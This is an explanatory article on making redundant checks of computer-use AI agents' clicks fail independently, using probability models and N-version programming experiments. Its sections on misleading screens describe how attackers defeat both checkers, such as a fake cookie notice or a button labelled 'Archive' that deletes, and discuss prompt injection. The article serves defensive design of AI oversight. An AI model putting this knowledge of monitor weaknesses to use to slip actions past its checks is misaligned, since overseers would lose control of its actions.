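# Making Redundant Checks on an AI Agent's Actions Fail Independently

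## What it means to check an agent's action twice

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. It can fill in a form, rename a file or sort a mailbox through the same windows and buttons that a person uses, so it also works with programs that have no programming interface. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer such models. The models sometimes misread the screen, which can lead them to delete a file by mistake or send a message to the wrong person. Developers therefore often have a second model, ordinary code or a person check the agent's proposed actions, with the power to stop them.

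Engineers call checking an action twice redundancy, and its value depends on how the checks fail. A second check that goes wrong on the same screens as the first adds work but very little safety. Designers need to find where the two checks could go wrong together and make them differ there.

### One step of an agent

An agent works in a loop. In Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, the loop has four steps: the application sends the model the user's request and a screenshot, the model returns an action, the application carries it out, and a new screenshot goes back to the model. The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) compresses one turn into a line:

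*a*ₜ ~ π(*g*, *o*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

Here *g* is the user's goal, *o*ₜ the current observation of the screen, *m*ₜ what the agent has kept from earlier steps, and *a*ₜ the action that the policy π (in practice, a model) produces from these three inputs. The agent gets new information about the screen only through *o*ₜ.

The model is usually a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. It performs three steps between the screenshot and the click. In perception, it works out what is on the screen and where. In selection, it chooses which of those elements serves the task. In grounding, it turns a description of the chosen element into the coordinates to click. A single model often does all three in one pass, and its output need not show where one step ended and the next began.

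Suppose a user asks an agent to archive a message from her landlord. Above the open message, the mail program shows a row of small, unlabelled grey icons: an archive box centred at (410, 320) and, beside it, a bin centred at (450, 320). The agent mistakes the bin for the archive icon but makes no other error. It finds the centre of the icon it chose and returns click (450, 320), which moves the message to the bin.

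The same click could also have other causes. The agent might recognise both icons and choose the archive box, yet return coordinates forty pixels too far to the right. This is a grounding error. *VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that means to press "Order" and hits "Share". Or the agent might recognise both icons and select the bin because it thinks the user wants the message out of sight. From outside, both cases look identical to a misread icon. *Tactile* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) attributes this to control by screenshot, which does not separate the choice of target, the physical action and the evidence of success, so developers struggle to tell which of them caused a failed step. The difference matters when designing a check, because a second look that catches wrong coordinates may be useless against a misread icon.

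### What a click leaves out

A checker that receives only "click (450, 320)" can't evaluate the action or even tell where the click will land, because coordinate systems differ. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses pixels measured from the left edge and the top, in that order. Google's models use a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, so the same pair means pixel (648, 288) on the 1,440 by 900 window in Google's sample code. In *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude, coordinates refer to the screenshot as the application sent it, so an application that halves the width and height of its screenshots must double Claude's numbers before it clicks.

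Knowing where a click will land is not enough to know what it will do. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) contrast a click with a command such as send_email(to, subject, body), whose name and arguments show what will happen. The same click could log a user in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is under it. Any check on a click must therefore itself find out what is there. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with the same pair of coordinates.

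Some agents explain their actions in words. Google's newer models attach an "intent" to each click, such as "Click the search box to type the destination." This helps a person who reads the log, but the same model produces both the intent and the click's coordinates from the same screenshot. In the mailbox example, the intent would be "Archive the message", and a checker, human or otherwise, that compared only this sentence with the user's request would find that they match.

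Google's Chrome browser has a check close to this situation. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that vetoes proposed actions that do not serve the user's goal. Google shows the critic only metadata about the action, never the unfiltered page, to defend against prompt injection, in which text on a page poses as instructions to the agent. Parker does not list what the metadata includes, so it is unclear whether the critic would stop the click on the bin. The metadata would expose the error if it included a label taken from the page, but a description written by the planning model would repeat the error.

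### A verification route as a chain

A verification route is one complete path from evidence about the screen to a verdict on a proposed action. It has five links:

**source of evidence → encoding → perception → selection → verdict**

The source is whatever the route consults, such as the pixels of the screen. The encoding is the form in which that evidence reaches the model, such as a screenshot shrunk to a certain size or a text list of buttons. Perception works the same way in the checker as in the agent. For a checker, selection means deciding whether the element at the click point is the one that serves the task. The verdict is to approve or object.

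By the time an agent proposes a click, it has already followed such a route, so its proposal amounts to a first approval. Suppose a second model then receives the same screenshot and is asked whether click (450, 320) will archive the message. The icon is small, and the second model learnt about icons from much the same pictures as the agent did, so it also mistakes the bin for the archive icon. Its reasoning about the task is faultless, but it approves the wrong click because it has misread the icon.

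A miss is a wrong action that a check lets through. This miss comes from a shared perception failure, which is a misreading of the screen that affects two verification routes at once.

The encoding link is easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* recommends that developers shrink screenshots before sending them, because this improves click accuracy. Shrinking also removes detail, and Claude has a zoom command that fetches one region at full resolution when small text or a button label is illegible. If an application gives the same shrunken picture to both the agent and the checker, neither can see the details that shrinking blurred, such as the few pixels of lid that may distinguish a box from a bin, regardless of who trained them.

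### Three ways to change the second route

One option is to use a checker from a different model family (a group of models that share a developer, a base model or much of their training). A different model interprets the same screenshot, and it may correctly recognise this mail program's bin. However, it may also have learnt from the same web pages and icon sets as the first model, in which case it can repeat the mistake.

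Another option is for the checker to read the page structure instead of the picture. Most screens have one, a machine-readable list of the elements on display. For a web page this is the DOM (Document Object Model), from which the browser draws the page. For a desktop program it is often an accessibility tree, which exists to support screen readers for blind users. Liu and colleagues explain in *Tactile* that an entry may hold an element's role, name, state, position and supported actions. In the mailbox, the checker would look up which element covers the point (450, 320) and find a button named "Delete", without having to recognise a drawing of a bin.

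OpenAI's developer guide contains a small version of this check, written as ordinary code with no model in it. Before each click the program asks the browser for the box around the one control that the agent may press. If the box has its left edge at *x*₀, its top edge at *y*₀, width *w* and height *h*, the click at (*x*, *y*) goes through only when

*x*₀ ≤ *x* < *x*₀ + *w* and *y*₀ ≤ *y* < *y*₀ + *h*.

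Here the programmer has named the right control in advance. A general mail agent has no control named in advance, so its checker must still judge whether "Delete" fits the request, though that is much easier than judging what the grey shape depicts.

Page structure also has gaps. Liu and colleagues warn that real accessibility trees are often incomplete, noisy, stale or misleading, and they list icon-only controls among the cases where their tool falls back on the picture. If the programmer never named the bin button, the lookup returns nothing useful. A caption, a short description of what an icon or screen region shows or does, can fill the gap, but a model has to write it from the pixels, so the check depends on visual perception again. If the agent and the checker both use the same caption, an error in it misleads them both.

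The remaining option keeps the same model and screenshot but changes the order of the questions. The question "Will this click archive the message?" suggests an answer, and the model may well take an ambiguous grey shape for an archive box once it has read the word "archive". The checker can instead first answer "What does the icon at (450, 320) show?", record the answer, and only then compare it with what the agent intended. If the model answers "a bin with a lid", the conflict with archiving is plain. The new order doesn't help if the model misreads the icon without any prompting.

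In a related agent by Foerster and colleagues, the planner writes the whole plan without seeing the screen. During the run, one model call describes the current screen, and a separate call compares that description with a condition from the plan, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The prompts in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) also put a description before a judgement, but the describing stage receives the action along with the changed regions, so the intent behind the action can bias the description. The judging stage also receives the screenshots, but its instructions rank the written description above them as "ABSOLUTE GROUND TRUTH", so an error in the description is likely to reach the verdict.

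The table marks which links the second route has in common with the agent's own in each arrangement.

| Link | Same model, same screenshot | Different model family | Label from page structure | Description before intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of evidence | Shared | Shared | Separate | Shared |
| Encoding | Shared | Same picture, processed by a different model | Separate | Shared |
| Perception | Shared | Separate, as far as training differs | Separate, if the label exists | Same model, without the agent's suggestion |
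| Selection | Shared | Separate, as far as training differs | Shared if the same model judges the label | Same model, working from a fixed description |
| Verdict | Shared if the instructions match | Shared if the instructions match | Shared if the instructions match | Comparison of description and intent |

Every column has some overlap. Developers can combine the changes, for instance by giving the page structure to a model from another family, but this makes the system more complex.

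### When the two checks disagree

Two checks need a rule for combining their verdicts. Under the veto rule, the system blocks an action if either check rejects it. A wrong click then gets through only when both checks approve it, so adding a check can never increase the number of misses. How much it reduces them depends on how often the two checks err on the same screens.

The veto rule also produces false alarms, because a single mistaken objection is enough to block a correct action. If the user had asked the agent to delete her landlord's message, a checker that treats every bin as dangerous would block the correct click. Liu and colleagues saw this happen with a Trash button in their tests in *Visual Confused Deputy*. Using two routes that err on different screens helps catch misses, but their false alarms will also tend to fall on different screens, so the veto rule blocks more correct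 actions in total.

### Before the click and after it

All the checks on the bin icon so far happen before the click. Many systems instead check the result afterwards. In *Don't Act Blindly* (2026), the agent states the effect it expects from each action, then judges from the next screen whether it occurred. *VLAA-GUI* (2026) uses a fixed list of expected effects: a click on a button should bring up a dialog, a tab or a highlight, and typing should leave the text in the field. Qian's critic compares the screenshots from before and after the action and can return "wrong target" as an error type. Qian recommends this over scoring candidate actions in advance, because advance scoring has to use a predicted image of the next screen, while the later check uses the real one.

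In the mailbox example, a check that expects archiving to remove the message from the inbox would also pass if the agent deleted the message. A "Moved to bin" notice at the foot of the screen would reveal the error if the check reads it. Waiting until after the click to check therefore has an advantage, because the click can produce new evidence, and in words instead of an icon.

The drawback of checking afterwards is that the action has already happened. The user can probably restore a deleted message, but she cannot reverse a payment so easily. Anthropic advises developers who want human confirmation to ask for it before each action, because Claude may return several actions at once and so complete a consequential operation within one turn. The company also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action has succeeded, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after every step and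 evaluate the result. A system can use both kinds of check, one to prevent a wrong action and the other to detect a failed one. OpenAI's sample code checks that the click falls within the permitted box, checks again at the moment of clicking in case the page has moved, and then inspects the page itself before reporting success.

### Honest errors and misleading screens

The misread bin is an honest error because nobody drew the icon to deceive an agent. Other screens are deliberately misleading. For example, Foerster and colleagues place a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, so an agent that tries to dismiss the notice lands on the attacker's site.

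Using different encodings or model families helps against honest errors to the extent that the two routes misread different icons. An attacker, however, controls what the screen shows, and can look for something both routes depend on or prepare a separate deception for each. For example, a button on a hostile page can look like an archive box and be named "Archive" in the DOM, but delete the message. A checker from another model family that describes the icon first and has full access to the DOM would still find no discrepancy.

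## How much a second check gains when failures are related

Under the veto rule, the value of a second check depends on the joint miss rate, which is the share of wrong actions that get past both checks. If the checks fail independently, a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, and the joint rate is the product of the two miss rates. Checks that judge the same screens rarely fail independently, so the joint rate can be much higher than that product.

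### From correlation to joint misses

Suppose each of two checks misses a share *p* of the wrong actions that an agent proposes. Let *M*₁ be 1 if check 1 misses a particular wrong action and 0 if it catches it, and define *M*₂ in the same way for check 2. The product *M*₁*M*₂ is 1 only if both miss, so its average over all wrong actions is the joint miss rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance:

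P(both miss) = E[*M*₁*M*₂] = *p*² + Cov(*M*₁, *M*₂)

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives the same short proof for redundant paths through a system of AI agents. Covariance is hard to interpret alone because its possible size depends on *p*. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation *r*, which *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) uses to describe how far AI validators fail together. A quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so

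P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.10, the joint miss rate is 1% when *r* = 0 and 3.7% when *r* = 0.3. When *r* = 1, both checks miss the same actions, so the second check adds nothing. The table compares checks that each miss 10% of wrong actions with checks that each miss 1%. The reduction is the single miss rate divided by the joint miss rate. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) applies the same ratio to pairs of programs written by language models.

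| Correlation *r* | Both miss (*p* = 10%) | Reduction | Both miss (*p* = 1%) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10-fold | 0.01% | 100-fold |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 5.3-fold | 0.11% | 9.2-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 2.7-fold | 0.31% | 3.3-fold |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 1.6-fold | 0.60% | 1.7-fold |
| 1 | 10% | none | 1% | none |

At *r* = 0.3, making both checks ten times more accurate barely changes how much the second one reduces the failure rate. The second check reduces that rate by a factor of 1/(*r* + *p*(1 − *r*)), which can never exceed 1/*r*.

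How serious related failures look depends on the measure. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports the share of the gain expected under independence that a group of programs achieves by majority vote. For two equally accurate checks under the veto rule, that share is 1 − *r*, or 70% when *r* = 0.3. But with the same *r*, 3.7 times as many wrong actions get through as independence would predict.

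If nobody has measured the correlation between two checks' failures, you can infer very little from their individual miss rates about how often both will miss. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives bounds on the probability that several events happen together, without assuming anything about how the events depend on each other. Applied to two checks that each have a 10% miss rate, these bounds put the rate at which both miss between zero and 10%.

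### Hard screens are hard for every checker

The best-known explanation of this correlation comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that having teams work separately isn't enough to produce the independent failures that supporters had hoped for.

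Eckhardt and Lee's model has two random draws. One picks a program from those that teams might have written, and the other picks an input from those that arise in use. The central quantity is θ(*x*), the share of possible programs that fail on input *x*. They called it the intensity of coincident errors, and later authors call it the difficulty function. For an agent, *x* is a wrong action together with its screen, and θ(*x*) is the share of checkers a developer might have built that would miss the wrong action.

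For one fixed *x*, two checkers drawn separately both miss with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over the wrong actions that arise in use gives the joint miss rate, E[θ(*X*)²]. The average of θ(*X*) is the ordinary miss rate *p*, and the variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Therefore

P(both miss) = E[θ(*X*)²] = *p*² + Var(θ(*X*))

This variance is zero only if every wrong action is equally hard to spot, and positive otherwise. When it is positive, the checkers both miss a wrong action more often than independence predicts, even though there was no copying and they fail independently on each screen.

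Suppose each checker misses 5% of the wrong actions on nine tenths of the screens and 55% on the remaining tenth, which is full of tiny unlabelled icons. Its average miss rate is 10%. Two such checkers both miss 0.25% of the wrong actions on the easy screens and 30.25% on the hard ones, or 3.25% overall. The hard screens account for 93% of these joint misses. Adding a third checker of the same kind lowers the joint miss rate only to 1.7%, compared with 0.1% if all three failed independently.

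The correlation in this example is 0.25, but that number describes neither the easy screens nor the hard ones. For this reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single coefficient could capture the problem. A low failure rate doesn't make failures independent either, because the dependence comes from how unevenly they are spread across inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five inputs, one of which accounts for 99% of use and never causes a failure. A single program fails 0.58% of the time and a pair fails together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

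*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) explains the effect with two similar pumps in an emergency cooling system. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably stressful for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. Similarly, if an agent clicks the wrong thing, the screen is probably a hard one, so a checker is more likely to misjudge it too. A checker may do very well on a test set of randomly generated wrong clicks and still miss many of a real agent's wrong clicks, so developers need to measure *p* on the agent's own errors.

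### Choosing methods that find different screens hard

Eckhardt and Lee's programs all come from one population, so they share one difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed two development methods, A and B, each with its own. On a fixed input, a program from A and a program from B both fail with probability θ_A(*x*)θ_B(*x*). Averaging as before gives

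P(both miss) = E[θ_A(*X*)θ_B(*X*)] = *p*_A · *p*_B + Cov(θ_A(*X*), θ_B(*X*))

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the joint failure rate falls below the product of the two separate rates.

For example, suppose half of an agent's wrong actions involve controls that the programmer never named, and the other half involve named controls with ambiguous drawings. Checker A reads the page structure and misses 18% of the wrong actions on unnamed controls and 2% of the others. Checker B reads the picture and has the opposite miss rates. Each checker misses 10% on average, but on either kind of control, both miss only 0.18 × 0.02, or 0.36%, of the wrong actions. If their failures were independent overall, both would miss 1%, and two separately built checkers of type A would both miss 1.64%.

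Forced diversity means requiring such differences instead of leaving them to chance. In software, a project manager might make the teams use different programming languages or test methods, as the makers of the Airbus A320's flight control software did. In the model, this gives each team a different probability of producing any particular program. For a screen check, forced diversity would mean requiring one route to read the picture and the other to read the page structure. Buying two models that read the same screenshot leaves diversity to chance, because it depends on whether their makers happened to do things differently.

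Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, the average of θ_Aθ_B is at most halfway between the averages of θ_A² and θ_B². A mixed pair therefore never misses more than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair, but it can miss more than the better of those two pairs. For example, if the checker that misses 5% of wrong actions on easy screens and 55% on hard ones is paired with a completely independent checker that misses 40% on every screen, the joint miss rate is 4%. With a second checker of the original kind, it is 3.25%.

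*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies this model to image classifiers and lists three conditions under which different design choices reduce common failures. The choices must be logically unrelated, their common failures must have different causes, and no method may be superior to the other. Page structure and pictures nearly meet the second condition, because a missing name and a confusing drawing are different faults. Whether one is more accurate than the other depends on the program.

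A negative covariance is not a safe assumption. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report one from an experiment with deliberately inserted errors, which they call contrived, and they see no way to justify assuming one in a real application. The benefit of mixing methods also depends on the rule for combining verdicts. Littlewood and Miller found no comparably simple result for systems in which two out of three programs must be right, and mixing methods can make such a system worse.

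### When both routes share the perception stage

The difficulty models treat each checker as a single unit, but two verification routes may share one stage and differ in the rest. Suppose perception fails on 5% of wrong actions, and the route always approves the action when this happens. When perception works, the later stages, such as selection, fail on 6% of the remaining wrong actions. A single route catches a wrong action only if both parts work, so it misses 1 − 0.95 × 0.94, or 10.7%, of wrong actions.

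Suppose we add a second route that uses the same reading of the screen but whose later stages fail independently of the first route's. The shared misreading causes both routes to miss 5% of wrong actions. They both miss one of the other 95% only if the later stages of both routes fail.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One route | 1 − 0.95 × 0.94 | 10.7% |
| Two routes, shared perception | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.06² | 5.3% |
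| The same, with later failures halved | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03² | 5.1% |
| The same, with perception failures halved instead | 0.025 + 0.975 × 0.06² | 2.9% |
| Two routes, independent perception | 0.107² | 1.1% |

Halving the later failures, for instance with a stronger reasoning model, would be a considerable engineering achievement, but it would lower the joint miss rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Independent perception lowers it by 4.2 points without making either route more accurate. Using a different model family for one route may give a result in between. If half of each route's perception failures are shared and the rest are independent, the joint miss rate is 3.2%.

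A formula from He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, separates the shared cause from any other dependence. Let *Z* be 1 when the shared stage fails and 0 otherwise:

Cov(*M*₁, *M*₂) = E[Cov(*M*₁, *M*₂ | *Z*)] + Cov(E[*M*₁ | *Z*], E[*M*₂ | *Z*])

The term E[Cov(*M*₁, *M*₂ | *Z*)] measures the dependence that remains once the state of the shared stage is fixed. It is zero here because the later stages fail independently. The whole covariance therefore comes from perception, and it corresponds to a correlation of 0.44.

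Reliability engineers often summarise common causes with a β-factor, the probability that when one channel fails, a common cause has made the others fail too. Littlewood cites hardware data with values between 0.07 and 0.4. He warns that the factor may rise as engineers improve the separate channels, because the improvements may not reduce the common faults. This happens in the layer example, where shared perception accounts for 47% of a single route's misses at first and 64% after the later failures have halved.

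Adding more routes can't bring the joint miss rate below 5% either if they all depend on the same reading. Dietrich and List (2004) proved a similar result for juries in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below one.

### The price of the veto rule

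Suppose each check raises a false alarm on 8% of correct actions. If the false alarms are independent, both checks approve a correct action with probability 0.92², or 84.6%. The veto rule therefore blocks 15.4% of correct actions, nearly twice as many as one check alone.

Correlation reduces the number of harmless actions blocked, because two false alarms on the same action block only one action. With a correlation of 0.3 between false alarms, the rule blocks 13.2% of harmless actions. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) shows both effects with one pair of processing steps. Compared with independence, the measured correlation made it 15% less likely that at least one step failed and 6.7 times more likely that both did.

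Whether a second check is worth the extra correct actions it blocks depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed actions are wrong, and each check misses 10% of wrong actions and blocks 8% of correct ones. One check stops 45 wrong actions and blocks 76 correct ones. An independent second check stops 4 or 5 more wrong actions and blocks about 70 more correct ones. If the two checks' misses have a correlation of 0.3, the second check stops only about 3 more wrong actions.

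False alarms also add up over a task. If they are independent from step to step, a task of twenty correct clicks runs without interruption 19% of the time with one check and less than 4% of the time with two under the veto rule, which lets either check block an action. Blocking an action only if both checks flag it cuts false alarms to 0.6% but lets 19% of wrong actions through. The veto rule makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo, where a miss does far more harm than an unnecessary question to the user. Developers can run the second check on those actions alone.

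### Errors that agree on the same wrong target

So far each check has only approved or objected. For a wrong action, a yes-or-no question has just one wrong answer, so two mistaken checks always agree. A developer can instead have each route name the element that serves the task, and let the click go ahead only if both routes name the same one. If one route picks the bin and the other picks the printer icon, both are wrong, but the mismatch stops the action. An error passes only if both routes name the same wrong target:

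P(error passes) = P(both wrong) × P(same target | both wrong)

Suppose both routes are wrong at once 3.7% of the time. If each picks at random among ten wrong controls, they pick the same one a tenth of the time, so an error passes the check 0.37% of the time. Real mistakes are less evenly spread. If 80% of them fall on the bin because it resembles the archive box, and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine controls, two mistaken routes agree 64% of the time and an error passes 2.4% of the time. If the routes share perception, the rate is closer to 3.7%, because a single misreading gives both the same wrong target.

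*The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) reaches a similar criterion for groups of AI validators. It recommends measuring how much of the validators' voting weight can land on one invalid answer, and treats the number of nominally different models or prompts as a poor substitute.

Eckhardt and Lee counted a majority of wrong outputs as a system failure even when the outputs differed, because they were considering applications such as flight control and assumed that no higher authority could step in. A computer-use agent can usually stop and ask its user, so a mismatch only delays it. Routes that name targets need a common way to identify them, such as matching a click's coordinates to an element in the page structure.

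### What the models assume

The results of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller are averages over programs that teams might have written. A developer has one particular pair of checkers, which may be much better or worse than the average pair. Littlewood and colleagues point out that in Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of a program, some three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions. The difficulty function is also practically impossible to estimate for a new system, because estimating it would take many separately built versions.

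The alternative is to run the actual pair of checks on known wrong actions and count how many both checks miss, but this takes a lot of data. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that it takes about 4,600 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in a thousand. By the same reasoning, it takes about 460 wrong actions without a joint miss to be 99% confident that the joint miss rate is below 1%.

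Eckhardt and Lee also assume that inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution, but an agent works through a series of screens in the same program. If two checks misread that program's bin icon once, they may misread it every time. The estimated long-run rate of misses can be accurate even when the misses come in clusters, with many users unaffected and a few losing many messages.

An attacker violates this assumption more seriously. The models weight each screen by how often it occurs in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for a screen on which θ_A(*x*)θ_B(*x*) is close to one and presents it to the agent. Such a screen may be so rare in ordinary use that it adds nothing measurable to the joint miss rate. A correlation measured on honest errors therefore cannot be used to estimate how often an attack will succeed.

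Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, defend the use of probability in security because a defender can't know when the next successful attack will come. They accept that the pattern of successful attacks changes once intruders find a hole, since the intruders may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. They also think past data may help to forecast vandalism by large crowds but is of little use for forecasting a one-off attack by a hostile government. They consider probability models most useful for comparing designs, because one design can be better than another across a wide range of assumed probabilities.

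He and Yu compare review setups without using probabilities. They count the smallest number of faults, from an explicit list, that can reach enough reviewers to authorise an action. Two model families that read the same screenshot score 1, because one corrupted screenshot reaches both. One model that reads two separate sources can score 2, provided the list leaves out faults in the model itself. The score also depends on how far back the list traces each source. In their example, two reviewers that query different interfaces score 2, but only 1 if the list includes the database behind both interfaces. By the same count, a screenshot and the page structure are two sources when the fault is a badly drawn icon, but only one when the page's author is the attacker.

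## Experiments and accidents with redundant software and sensors

Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that separately written programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, but not how much more often. Software engineers measured this in the 1980s, and their experiments are the oldest direct evidence on whether separate development makes failures independent.

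### The conjecture behind N-version programming

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, which takes a vote among separately written programs, in 1978. The method's "fundamental conjecture," as Avizienis called it, is that teams working separately will rarely leave faults that cause similar errors at the same point in two versions.

Many engineers made the stronger assumption that the failures are statistically independent. Three programs that each fail once in a thousand runs would then all fail together only once in a billion. Some concluded that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and one suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

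Working systems already relied on redundant programs. In the Airbus A310, two programs ran the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the programs disagreed. Both designs resemble the veto rule because a disagreement stops the action.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

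Knight and Leveson tested statistical independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), because no experiment can refute a claim of "low probability" that gives no number. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write the decision program for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar points, works out which of fifteen geometric conditions they meet, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

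Nine versions came from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. Each had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. The tests were different for each version, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a "gold" program that had been through several million tests. They counted a version as failing on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 results differed from the gold program's.

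The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight versions failed.

To see how many joint failures chance alone would produce, let *p*ᵢ be the failure rate of version *i*. If failures are independent, the probability *P*₀ that no version fails on an input is the product of all the (1 − *p*ᵢ). The probability *P*₁ that exactly one fails follows from the same rates, which leaves

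*P*_more = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁

for two or more. The measured rates give about 127 joint failures in a million inputs, a tenth of the number observed. The test statistic divides the excess by the standard deviation expected under independence, with *K* as the observed number of joint failures and *n* as the number of inputs:

*z* = (*K* − *nP*_more) / √(*nP*_more(1 − *P*_more))

A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Knight and Leveson obtained 100.51.

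Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than others. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. Of the 162 pairs with one program from each university, 126 never failed together, but 72 of those include a program that never failed at all.

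Some versions failed together because their programmers had made the same mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, since they do if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One version failed 231 times because of this, and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to a poor grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear about this case. When they asked the programmers which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were very similar.

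Programs can fail together because of different faults. Many of the faults behind the joint failures looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the programs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) offered a model of how such faults coincide. Two checks on an agent's click could likewise fail on the same crowded screen, one because it misreads the icon and the other because it misreads the window's title.

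### How much redundancy still gained

Knight and Leveson noted in their paper that redundancy can still be useful when versions don't fail independently. They later published average failure rates for single versions and for majority votes among three versions, using data from their own experiment and two others.

| Experiment | One version | Majority of three | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 programs | 0.07% | 0.004% | about 18-fold |
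| NASA and four universities, 20 programs | 0.6% | 0.02% | 30-fold |
| Kelly, 18 programs | 27% | 20% | 1.4-fold |

The last row is hard to compare with the others because the inputs in John Kelly's experiment may have been deliberately difficult. The 18-fold gain in Knight and Leveson's experiment is substantial, but if failures had been independent, the majority's failure rate would have been about one in a million instead of 40 in a million.

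A pair of programs that stops whenever the two disagree does better than a majority vote of three, because an error gets through only when both programs fail. Averaged over the 162 pairs with one program from each university, both programs failed on about 11 inputs in a million. That is roughly a sixtieth of the failure rate of a single program, but 30 times the rate expected if failures were independent. For two equally reliable programs, these figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.015. When failures are this rare, even such a small correlation accounts for nearly all the joint failures.

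Whether such a gain is enough depends on the target. US aviation rules required failures of critical systems to be "extremely improbable", which in practice meant a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. A calculation that assumes versions fail independently can suggest that a system meets this target when its real failure rate is far higher. Knight and Leveson therefore advised against relying on N-version programming in crucial systems until there was more evidence. They didn't rule out reaching the required reliability with more versions, provided the calculation allowed for coincident errors.

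### The dispute over the method

Avizienis and his former students Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph objected that the experiment had not followed N-version programming properly. They said it had used a short acceptance test, a problem that took only six pages to specify, and "classroom programmers" with no prescribed development method. Their own study at UCLA used six programming languages and a 64-page specification. Of the 82 faults its teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. They thought a rigorous process would have caught most of the faults Knight and Leveson found.

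In 1990, Knight and Leveson answered these objections one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their students had tested the programs before the acceptance test, and the programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The long UCLA specification prescribed algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ. Experience didn't seem to prevent joint failures. The program written by a participant with more than ten years of professional experience had faults that caused failures correlated with those of a program written by a student with none.

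Knight and Leveson's most important answer to their critics was that the UCLA study counted identical faults, whereas a voter compares outputs, and different faults can produce wrong outputs on the same input. The UCLA publications did not test whether failures were independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes the NASA experiment, whose test also rejected independence. The critics therefore had no measurements that contradicted Knight and Leveson's on this question. Nobody had compared two processes on the same problem, so it was still unknown whether a stricter process would have reduced the number of joint failures.

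Joseph also objected that Knight and Leveson, like Eckhardt and Lee, counted a failure whenever a majority of versions was wrong, even if the wrong answers differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed, since otherwise a program that aborted every time would count as perfectly reliable. That is a good reply for a missile defence system, but Joseph's definition suits an agent that can ask its user.

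### One program on several versions of the input

Paul Ammann and John Knight studied a method they called data diversity, which keeps the program and changes the input, whereas N-version programming does the opposite. Their study is included in the NASA report *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987). They had noticed that programs often pass many tests and then fail on one special case, yet work on values very close to it. A slightly different form of the same input might therefore avoid the fault.

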